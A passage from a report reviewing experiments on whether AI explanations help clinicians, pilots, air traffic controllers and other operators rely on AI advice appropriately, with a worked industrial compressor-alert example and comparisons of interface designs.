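If the law or a safety case requires a person to make the decision, the AI can't be used alone, so the human-AI pair should be compared with the unaided person rather than with whichever of the two performs better alone. The experiments also differed greatly and rarely resembled a control room. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or people doing short online tasks for pay.

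### Clinicians and a biased model

Explanations might expose a model that has learned the wrong thing, which is a good reason to show them. An experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023 tested this on about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), the participants read case descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

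Each clinician judged two cases without AI and then six with it. In three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One version tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients. Some clinicians also got an explanation that highlighted what the model had used, which for that version was body fat.

| Help | Accuracy | Change from no help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
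| Sound model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

If clinicians had taken the highlighted fat as a warning, the explanation should have helped far more with the biased model than with the sound one. It raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points with the biased model and 1.5 with the sound one. Clinicians who saw the explanation still lost about four-fifths as much accuracy to the biased model as those who didn't.

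These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. Without explanations, the 2.9-point gain on sound cases cancels out the 11.3-point loss on biased ones when about 20% of cases are biased. With explanations, the break-even point rises to about 33%. That increase would be useful if it were real, but it rests on differences of one or two points, and the researchers did not conclude that explanations protected anyone.

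This result is discouraging because the clue was about as plain as such clues get. Some clinicians may not have looked at the highlighted area for long, or may have assumed the model had found something there that they couldn't see. Even those who noticed the problem learned only that the model's reason was bad, and they still had to work out from the X-ray and the blood results whether the patient had heart failure.

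### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Fok and Weld attribute the failures to this last difficulty. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the model reached it.

Their main example is a maze. If the AI labels the maze solvable without an explanation, a person can only trust the label or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can trace it and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. She accepts the routes that work and spends her time on the mazes where the AI was wrong. Human and AI can then do better together than either alone, even if the AI is the weaker of the two. The explanation is useful here because finding an answer takes much longer than checking one, as with a sudoku.

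The form of an explanation matters less than whether it lets the reader check the answer. If an AI says where Albert Einstein was born and highlights the relevant sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader still cannot tell whether it is right, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

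A list of influential inputs usually doesn't help a user check the model's answer. It may reassure her when the model is wrong for a believable reason, or lead her to reject a correct answer when she notices that the model reached it for a bad reason. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to solve the problem from scratch, so the list saves her no time.

Checking an explanation can also sometimes confirm the AI's conclusion but not refute it. If the route an AI draws through a maze runs through a wall, that route is wrong, but there may be another way out. Similarly, if a technician finds nothing wrong with the bearing named in an alert, the bearing is probably fine, but the filter may still be clogged. The operator shouldn't clear the alert just because the bearing passed inspection.

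Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the user verify the answer. A person who solves a problem by intuition and then writes out a proof gives an unfaithful account of her thinking, but others can still use the proof to check the answer. Fok and Weld also cite experiments in which people decided no better with readable models than with post hoc explanations. These results count against Rudin's case for readable models, at least for the individual user.

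Explanations probably need to be faithful to what the model responded to if they are to help operators, because most alerts come without proof and only indicate what to check. If the explanation names a bearing but the model was responding to something else, the operator learns little about the alert from a normal bearing reading.

Many alerts also concern the future. At 14:00 nobody can verify that a power line will overload at 14:40, or that a patient will develop sepsis by the evening. The operator can only check the inputs, which makes the prediction more or less credible, as with the hand-held instrument on the compressor. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree. They expect that a route drawn 90% of the way through the maze would still help.

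Their evidence is weaker because they decided which explanations allow verification after the results were known, which makes a good fit easier to achieve. They do offer a prediction that others could test. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest. They expect complementary performance if the explanation shows the shortest route to each exit, but not if it shows only the shortest route to the AI's chosen exit, because that doesn't show that the other exits are further away.

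### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran maze experiments of this kind, explain overreliance as a choice about effort. People weigh what a check would cost them against what it would gain them, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worth it. In the simplest version, if *q* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer and *c* the cost of a check that catches every error, a person should check when

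*qL* > *c*.

If an AI is wrong 20% of the time and each accepted error causes ten minutes of extra work, checking an answer saves an average of two minutes, not counting the time the check takes. If the operator can check only by solving the problem from scratch, which takes five minutes, it is sensible for her to accept the answer, even though one in five will be wrong. If an explanation cuts the check to thirty seconds, she should use it. A list of influential inputs may also take thirty seconds to read, but if she still needs five minutes to find out whether the answer is right, reading the list only adds to her work.

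According to the formula, checking becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, a check is worth 12 seconds, so even the 30-second check takes longer than it is worth. In safety-critical work the loss *L* is usually much larger, which should make people check more. But the operator does the checking, while the company and the public bear most of the loss, and on a busy shift a check also takes time from other alerts. A plant that wants operators to check has to make checking quick or give them time for it.

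### Learning from outcomes

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that the design of the experiments is partly to blame for the poor results. In a typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, had no practice, and were not told the right answer after each case. They therefore had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable, or what its explanations looked like when it was wrong.

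The team went back to the 74 papers behind the review by Vaccaro and colleagues and recorded which experiments gave such outcome feedback. Only 10 papers had any, and they supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. The figures below again compare human and AI together with the better of the two, with 95% credible intervals in brackets:

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
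| Experiments with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

People who got explanations without feedback clearly did worse with the AI than the better of the person or the AI alone. With feedback, the estimate is positive, but the interval includes zero, so it doesn't establish that the combination produces complementary performance. The evidence for a difference between people with and without feedback is stronger (0.60, interval 0 to 0.94). In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

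None of the 74 papers tested feedback by randomly giving it to some people and not others. The analysis therefore compares experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern after controlling for the other factors in the original review one at a time, but an unrecorded factor could still explain it. The result for explanations combined with feedback also rests on just 24 effect sizes. This evidence is too weak to support the claim in their abstract that explanations help "only when humans can learn to verify the AI's reliability through feedback".

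The idea is still plausible, and it is consistent with the argument about verification. A list of inputs doesn't let an operator check the AI's current answer, but after a hundred cases with known outcomes she may notice that the AI is usually wrong when outside temperature is at the top of the list. Berger and colleagues had the results of individual cases for three experiments, in which people gradually came to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

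Operators get much worse feedback than participants in an experiment. When they act on an alert and nothing happens, they often can't tell whether the alert was real. The compressor had 95 real alerts in nearly two years, or about one a week. If five crews share the shifts, each crew sees a real alert about every five weeks, and in that time there are more than a hundred false ones across all shifts. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder. A plant could partly make up for this by replaying old alerts with known outcomes in training.

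### Doctors reading brain scans

A more favourable result for explanations came in October 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which doctors looked for bleeding inside the skull. This is very probably the trial summarised in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), because both papers describe a 2023 experiment in which 125 participants each read 50 head scans under the same three conditions.

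Fifty of the participants were radiologists, and the other 75 were trainees or doctors from other fields. They read every scan three times in separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's verdict and once with the verdict and annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

Compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). A doctor who is right 80% of the time alone would then be right about 88% of the time. But this comparison combines the effect of the annotations with the effect of being told the right answer, and it leaves out the cases in which the AI was wrong. The earlier summary reports that annotated advice reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed, but gives no figures for how much the annotations added.

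One would expect that pattern if annotations work by making answers easy to check. A doctor can look at a marked spot and see whether there is blood. When the AI reports no bleed, it has nothing to mark, and the doctor still has to search the whole scan. Checking also takes time, and correct annotated advice did not make doctors significantly faster than working without AI.

Both accounts emphasise that doctors made more mistakes by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. This is partly because the AI was usually right. If it gives 40 correct verdicts and 10 wrong ones, a doctor who rejects 10% of the correct verdicts and accepts 30% of the wrong ones makes four mistakes through underreliance and three through overreliance. She makes more of the first kind even though she is three times as likely to accept a wrong verdict as to reject a correct one. She would also have made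 some of those four mistakes without any AI.

*Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar result for over 300 medical professionals, who judged knee scans, heart traces and other material before seeing the AI's advice. The advice raised their average accuracy by only two percentage points, and they ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. Specialists probably have more confidence in their own first judgment than the online participants in many earlier experiments had, often with good reason.

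*Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (Applied Radiology, 2024) reports that doctors in a chest X-ray experiment may have relied too much on AI that pointed to a specific area of the image. Healthcare in Europe puts the number of participating physicians at 220. A mark directs attention to one place, so a doctor may search the rest of the image less thoroughly.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

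*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent gain from written explanations. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

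| Advice | Accuracy of the advice | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists shown the model's step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than those shown only its diagnosis. But the model's advice was also five points better when it reasoned step by step, so radiologists who simply followed it would have done somewhat better even without reading the reasoning. A cleaner test would attach different explanations to the same diagnoses. The confidence interval around the 7.2 points runs from 0.3 to 14.2, and the difference was no longer significant at the usual 5% level after the team adjusted for the radiologists' experience and similar factors.

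The list of five possible diagnoses did surprisingly badly, given that doctors are trained to think in such lists. *Medizinische Diagnosen*, a press release from LMU München, one of the universities involved, reports that radiologists with the list followed wrong suggestions more often. Doctors may take such a list to be complete and stop looking for other diagnoses.

Another medical experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, had the opposite result. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians did best when they saw only the model's prediction. People also relied more on the AI if they saw the explanation before forming their own view, so designers also have to consider when to show it. The health-technology site DHInsights, apparently describing the same experiment, adds that the difference in physicians'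 accuracy was not statistically significant, but that their confidence corresponded better to whether they were right when they saw explanations. That could be valuable on a ward, where a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. A model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Explanations made the sonographers more confident, but some did worse with explanations than without.

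A hospital or plant would need many cases per person to find those people. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and the person is right in half of those cases, it takes about 400 cases with known answers to collect 20 in which the person could have kept a correct judgment against wrong advice. As with the operator discussed earlier, 20 cases would still leave the estimate of self-reliance uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

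## Designs that leave the judgement with the operator

In most experiments on explanations, people see the AI's answer and then decide whether to accept it. Designers can instead have the operator form her own view before she sees the answer, or give her evidence about several possible answers without recommending one. The system can also help her prepare before anything goes wrong, or warn her about the kinds of cases where it tends to fail.

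At the 05:40 compressor alert, vibration and temperature are both high, and the cause could be a worn bearing, a clogged filter or a faulty sensor. The operator has already seen the alert, so she can't judge independently whether something is wrong, but she can still diagnose the cause and choose the action herself.

### Judging before the answer appears

In the simplest version, the operator sees the two readings and has to enter a likely cause. She enters "faulty sensor", the usual cause. She sees the model's diagnosis, a worn bearing, and its reasons only after entering her answer, which she can then change. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function, which interrupts a quick judgment so that the person has to think. Hospitals use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose.

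Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's advice. Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. Some people decided before seeing the advice and could then revise their choice. Others had to click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds. The comparison groups had no AI, or saw the advice and an explanation immediately. The researchers made the simulated AI pick the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

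| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people accept wrong advice a quarter less often, but on the meals where the AI was wrong, they still did far worse than people who had no AI. Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, so forcing probably also led them to reject some correct advice, which offset some of the gain. On a stricter measure that also required the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly.

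The paper also reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The group averages support this only weakly. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were not significant. The stronger evidence is a correlation between trusting or liking the system and doing worse when the AI was wrong, though this may only mean that people who trust an AI follow it more.

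Buçinca and colleagues also used a questionnaire on how much people enjoy effortful thinking to see who benefited. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy it improved from 2% to 11% on the stricter measure, while the others' rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. On finding the ingredient, however, the two groups gained almost equally (8% to 29%, and 9% to 26%). These results give a plant some reason to check whether forcing helps all of its operators, but little reason to expect that it won't.

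People can also find it hard to give up a first answer. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it after AI assistance in 35% to 47% of cases, depending on the physician, so more than half of the first mistakes remained. The senior physicians all corrected wrong diagnoses more often than they abandoned correct ones. The compressor operator who has typed "faulty sensor" may likewise look for reasons to keep that diagnosis.

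For the plant, there is a side benefit. Every alert now yields the before-and-after judgments needed to measure appropriate reliance.

### Evidence for each cause and no verdict

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI". The system picks out the most likely options and offers evidence for and against each, and the person chooses which to examine. He argues that people naturally form a few hypotheses and test them, whereas a recommendation leads them to test the machine's hypothesis instead of their own.

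Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the idea into a working display with a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *x*,

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Adding weights is the same as multiplying odds, so the operator can also read each one as a factor. For the three causes of the compressor alert, the earlier probabilities give:

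| | Worn bearing | Clogged filter | Faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds from past alerts | 1 to 9 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 2 |
| Both readings are high | × 10.5 | × 0.7 | × 0.2 |
| Hand-held reading is normal | × 0.21 | × 2.2 | × 2.2 |
| Resulting probability | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The operator can see that the high readings point strongly to the bearing, and that the technician's normal reading cancels most of that. If she knows that someone recalibrated the sensors yesterday, she can discount the third column. Le and colleagues allow for such knowledge by letting the user scale each weight by its importance, down to zero for evidence she considers irrelevant. An evaluative display would leave out the bottom row, but the operator could still work out the verdict by multiplication.

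In a test of the approach, 302 members of the public judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about six of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and the third saw the evidence for all three price ranges.

| | Verdict and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every option |
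|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Showing people evidence for every option instead of a verdict reduced wrong acceptances by about 21 percentage points and raised wrong rejections by about 7, with no measurable loss of time. That is worthwhile when the model is wrong half the time. If the same rates held for a better model, it would stop reducing mistakes once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The true limit is probably lower, because a person who rejects a wrong answer can still choose another wrong one.

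Withholding the verdict also did not protect people when the evidence was misleading. For one house, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price, but the true price was high. In a follow-up where people explained their choices, everyone who saw the evidence for all options chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reported less favourable results. Its 375 participants, all in Germany, each estimated how likely it was that four people earned more than the median income. Those in the evaluative group had to click to see the evidence for and against. Their estimates were the least accurate of the five groups, though the differences could be due to chance. They also took 52 seconds per case, compared with 41 for people who saw only the AI's estimate. Only 63% of them opened both sides of the evidence every time, and layered displays have the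 same weakness. The method may work less well when people must click to see the evidence, or four cases may have been too few for them to learn how to use it.

In the most recent test, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people in Britain studied sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. All groups were about equally accurate, but people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, while those who got only a recommendation took 28.9.

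The groups differed in how much evidence they wanted before saying yes. Signal detection theory measures this with the criterion

*c* = −½ [ Z(*H*) + Z(*F*) ],

where *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of false ones she accepts, and Z converts each share into standard deviations. A lower *c* means that she says yes more readily. Compared with people who had no AI, those with a recommendation had a *c* lower by 0.19, and those who also got an explanation had one lower by 0.34. Without a recommendation, the difference was small enough to be chance.

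For example, an operator who accepts 69% of real alerts and 31% of false ones has a *c* of zero. If her *c* fell by 0.34 and her ability to tell real alerts from false ones stayed the same, she would accept 80% of the real alerts and 44% of the false ones.

Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, which it is for a forensic analyst who might accuse an innocent person. It could be an improvement for the compressor operator, because a missed fault costs her 50 times as much as a needless shutdown. She should therefore say yes readily, and the participants without AI were very reluctant to do so. The claim that experts are just as susceptible should also be read with caution, because the "experts" were members of the public who knew more about this kind of puzzle.

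These experiments make it fairly plausible that people follow a wrong model less often when it gives no verdict. It is doubtful that they decide better, because the only clear gain comes from a study that Miller co-wrote. His second study found no difference in accuracy, and the independent test found no benefit.

### Pilots choosing where to divert

An evaluative display still appears when a problem occurs. Continuous support starts during normal operation, so that the operator already has a plan if something goes wrong.

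Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this on diversions, when a flight can't reach its destination and the crew must choose another airport. Interviews and trials in an earlier study had suggested that pilots already do much of this work in advance, by keeping an eye on nearby airports and holding a plan B. The new experiment put 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, one at a time, in front of an A320 flight simulator with a tablet beside it. Eight pilots used each version of the software:

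| Version | In normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Table of nearby airports with weather, runways and fuel |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Same table, with up to three airports recommended |
| Continuous support | Table with possible problems in yellow and red | Same table, with the colours adjusted to the emergency |
| Both | As in continuous support | As in recommendations |

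Each pilot flew three scenarios. In the last, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but so many other flights were heading there that it would soon be full. The software had no data on traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots beforehand that it used only the information shown in the table.

Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with four who had continuous support, three who had both, and one who had the baseline. Only the difference between recommendations and the baseline was statistically significant. The groups were too small to establish that continuous support protects pilots from a bad recommendation, though the order of the results is consistent with that.

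Continuous support also introduced bias. The software marked slightly wet runways in red, and pilots who knew the runways were usable still found the colour hard to ignore. Several looked for an airport with no red markings.

When an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided about one and a half to two minutes faster than those with the baseline. Pilots given recommendations were no faster than those given continuous support, apparently because they spent the time they saved on checking the recommendations. When a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner than pilots with recommendations alone. Many of those with both had already settled on Casablanca for anything urgent, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. The 82-second difference is not significant at the usual 5%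 level (*p* = 0.073), so the paper's claim that the combination leads to faster decisions is stronger than its evidence.

Preparation helped less when another task came between the plan and the decision. The pilots needed several minutes to deal with the failed engine, and by then the aircraft had moved, so they had to consider the airports again.

Thirty of the 32 pilots said they most valued the quick overview of information, which even the baseline provided. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, and 11 didn't want them.

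On the compressor, continuous support might be a small panel that always shows the vibration trend, the age of the filter and whether the spare machine is ready. By 05:40 the operator would already know that vibration had been rising since midnight and that she could switch to the spare. The alert would then add only what is new. Zhang and colleagues also describe a proposed redesign of a sepsis tool that would suggest which laboratory tests would most reduce uncertainty about a patient. A similar tool for the compressor might suggest measuring the bearing next, so that the operator could find the answer herself.

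Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a similar combination in emergency medicine. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, 35 clinicians from six US health systems worked through 12 simulated cases of badly injured children. They had to decide within a time limit whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases a display organised the findings as they came in. In others it also gave a recommendation at the end, which was wrong a quarter of the time.

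The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the organised findings and a late recommendation as with no AI (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the findings alone they were 1.26 times as high, but that increase could be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98), as could the difference between the two displays. Neither display made people slower. Only two clinicians switched to a wrong answer after a wrong recommendation, while 15 switched to a right answer after a right one.

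The late recommendation can't explain the whole gain, though. Among final answers that clinicians gave before any recommendation appeared, 64% were right when a recommendation was due to follow and 55% when none was, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Some of that gap arises because people who later corrected a mistake aren't counted, and some may be luck.

### Telling operators where the model fails

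The pilots who chose Hanover had heard in advance that the software considered only what was in the table. A general warning at the start of a session is easy to forget an hour later, so attaching the warning to the cases it concerns may work better.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, automated this with a second model. They first trained an opaque model to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000, and it was right 80% of the time. They then trained a decision tree on the same people to predict whether the first model was right about each person. Each branch of the tree ends in a group of similar people, and the researchers could count how often the first model had been right in each group.

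In the experiment, 272 people each made 40 income predictions and learned after every one whether it was correct. One group worked alone. The rest saw the AI's prediction, either by itself or with one of three additions: a statement that the AI was 80% accurate, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar individuals. People did better with any of this information than with none. Both the confidence figure and the accuracy for similar individuals helped them judge when to follow the AI, and the second seemed to help slightly more.

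That small advantage is weak evidence about the value of explaining a model's weaknesses. Behzad and colleagues could have used the tree to give reasons, for instance that the model often errs on young people with long working hours, but they showed only a percentage because they worried about overloading people. They also chose the cases so that the confidence and accuracy figures always pointed the same way. The study therefore compared two numbers with similar content and different labels.

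The tree was right about the first model's mistakes only 66% of the time, on data where guessing would score 50%. This may be partly because it learned from mistakes the first model made on its own training data, where there were half as many as on new data. A plant would do better to train the tree on alerts from after the first model went live.

Suppose a decision tree trained on the compressor's 2,093 alerts separates out the 1,000 that came within an hour of a restart, when vibration is naturally high, and only 10 of those were real. The other 1,093 came during steady running and included the remaining 85 real faults. The screen could then show "restarted 40 minutes ago: 1 in 100 such alerts is real". During steady running, the figure would be nearly 8 in 100.

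The line is valuable to an operator who cannot check the alerts. Acting on every alert costs 1,998 units. If she dismisses the restart alerts and acts on the rest, needless shutdowns cost 1,008 and ten missed faults cost 500, for a total of 1,508. If she can send a technician, the line matters less, because a check would improve her decision in both situations. She might still use it to skip 1,000 checks when the technician is busy.

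The figure of 1 in 100 comes from only ten real faults in nearly two years. The true rate could plausibly be almost twice as high, close to the 2% threshold for acting. Warning operators that the model is weak in certain conditions also gives them a standing excuse to ignore the model in those conditions, so the plant would have to keep counting real faults.

### Training before use and feedback afterwards

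Operators can also learn a system's strengths and errors before they first use it. Researchers call this onboarding, and the pilots' questions suggest what it should cover. Only a few asked how the software worked internally, but 17 wanted to know what it took into account, for example whether the time to an airport included the approach. A compressor operator might ask whether "temperature" means the latest reading or an average over ten minutes.

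Replaying old alerts in training is difficult because so few of them are real. Forty alerts picked at random would contain about two real faults, too few to learn what a real one looks like. A set with 20 real and 20 false alerts would provide enough examples, but the trainee may come to expect that half of all alerts are real. The trainer would have to state the true rate, and perhaps finish with a long run of ordinary alerts.

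This risk appeared in Benk and Miller's experiment, in which people practised on ten sets of words with feedback and then judged ten more without it. Those who got a recommendation, with or without an explanation, demanded less evidence in the second half than in the first. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept the same standard. A display that gives recommendations can evidently teach trainees to demand less evidence while they learn the skill.

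Warning operators about bias during training is probably not enough. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. Having operators decide before they see the AI's recommendation doesn't guarantee that they learn, either. In a nutrition experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues describe, people learned when they saw the AI's explanation without its recommendation, but not when they made their own decision and then saw the recommendation.

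The reanalysis by Berger's team suggested that outcome feedback during use matters most where people also get explanations. For the compressor, that means telling the operator who handled the alert what the technician found, even if the finding arrives after her shift. In the forcing design, she could see the finding beside her own first answer and the model's.

### Comparing the costs

The effects on the two kinds of mistake, compared with showing a recommendation at once, were as follows:

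| Design | Time | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first, ask or wait (Buçinca and colleagues) | 30 seconds' delay in one version | 64% to 48% | Probably slightly more |
| Evidence for every option (Le and colleagues) | No clear change | 74% to 53% | 18% to 24% |
| Continuous support (Zhang and colleagues) | No clear change | 6 of 8 pilots to 4 of 8 | Not tested |
| Continuous support and a recommendation (Zhang and colleagues) | Perhaps faster when urgent | 6 of 8 pilots to 3 of 8 | Not tested |

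The percentages come from different tasks, so we can't use them to rank the designs. An accurate statement of the model's weak spots takes only a moment to read and should in principle reduce both kinds of mistake.

Suppose the changes that Le's team measured with house prices carried over to the compressor. The operator would avoid about 411 needless shutdowns and miss about six more real faults. If one missed fault is as bad as 50 needless shutdowns, the extra missed faults are as bad as 314 needless shutdowns, so the plant benefits overall. If one missed fault is worse than about 65 needless shutdowns, the plant would be better off showing the recommendation.

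The usual objection to these designs is that added steps delay correct action. A 30-second wait hardly matters with three compressor alerts a day, but in an alarm flood with ten alerts in ten minutes it would take up half the operator's time. Time pressure also weakens the case for having operators judge before they see the AI's advice. Mastrianni and colleagues review experiments, none of them with professionals, in which people in a hurry tended to stick to whichever prediction came first, the AI's or their own. In one experiment, people under time pressure answered faster when they saw the advice first, and were about as accurate.

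The best reply is that operators can do their thinking before the alarm. The pilots did much of theirs in normal flight, and the trauma clinicians formed a view while the findings were still coming in, so the recommendation added no time. However, in 134 of 408 decisions, the recommendation came too late, after the clinicians had answered and moved on.

A delay does harm only if it runs past the operator's deadline for deciding. The compressor operator may have an hour, and a technician needs ten minutes to reach the machine, so the operator has plenty of time to name a likely cause first, but a watch officer with 40 seconds to avoid a collision does not. Designers can set the software to skip the question when the deadline is close. They can also keep the controls available throughout, so that the operator can slow the compressor at once and work out the cause while it runs down.

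## Results with professional operators

Most of the experiments described so far tested members of the public on tasks they had never done before. The exceptions included studies of airline pilots choosing where to divert and security analysts sorting alerts. An air traffic controller with fifteen years' experience has her own way of keeping aircraft apart, and can turn to colleagues and procedures. An explanation might help her less than it would a beginner, because she can solve the problem without it, or more, because she can tell whether it makes sense.

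Little research covers how explainable AI works for professional operators. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, found 43 studies from 2015 to 2025 on how operators interact with such systems. Only 25 discussed situational awareness, trust or explainability in any depth, and only seven of those discussed explainability. Users helped evaluate the system in 11 of the 25. Mancuso and colleagues also conclude that researchers often mention trust but seldom measure it rigorously.

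Two of the 25 studies were about railways, while electric power and nuclear plants had four each. Air traffic control and healthcare had only one each, but that is probably because the search used the term "control room", which researchers in those fields seldom use. Rail dispatchers do work in control rooms, so the shortage of railway studies is more likely to be real. One of the two railway studies gave staff personalised explanations and interviewed them about how useful they were. This is little evidence for an industry whose dispatchers in Switzerland and Germany already work with automated routing advice.

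### Heatmaps for air traffic controllers

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested explanations on 11 experts and 10 students at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The experts had an average of 15 years of operational experience, and most were instructors at the school. The students were about to finish their training.

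The participants used a realistic simulator that showed aircraft that would come too close to each other. A program searched for course changes that would keep the aircraft apart and displayed its best solution in one of two ways. The plain display drew the new routes and listed the orders to give, in sequence. The other display added a heatmap of the routes the program had tried, with green for those that kept the aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart and red for those that brought them closer.

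This heatmap is more useful than those that colour the pixels of a photograph, because it shows the controller her alternatives and their consequences. She can see whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right, or how long she can wait before ordering the turn. If explanations help when they make an answer easy to check, this one has a good chance of helping.

Everyone used both displays, in varying order, and wore a headset that recorded brain activity. The researchers estimated workload from the ratio of two kinds of brain wave and used a questionnaire for the other measures.

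| Measure | With the heatmap | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, from brain activity | Lower | 0.034 |
| Willingness to use the tool, from the questionnaire | Higher | 0.048 |
| Acceptance, from brain activity | Perhaps higher | 0.070 |
| Expected effect on one's own work, from the questionnaire | No clear change | 0.620 |

The first two results were only just statistically significant, and neither would remain so after a standard correction for testing four measures. The effect on workload was also small, accounting for about 1.6% of the variation in that measure. The data for each display came from a single scenario, which followed a practice scenario.

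Lower workload is not always an improvement. The heatmap may have made the solution easier to understand, or it may have reassured the controllers enough that they checked it less. Brain activity alone doesn't show which happened, and the study did not measure how fast or how accurately anyone resolved the conflicts. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also suggest that such displays could reduce errors and speed up decisions.

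Students were more willing than experts to use the tool in either form, and expected it to affect their work more. In interviews, students generally preferred the heatmap, while experts ended up favouring the plain solution. The experts worried that the colours would clutter the radar picture and hide something important, and thought the heatmap was better suited to training and planning. The questionnaire answers showed no sign that the heatmap's effect depended on experience, but with groups of 11 and 10 people, such a difference could easily go undetected.

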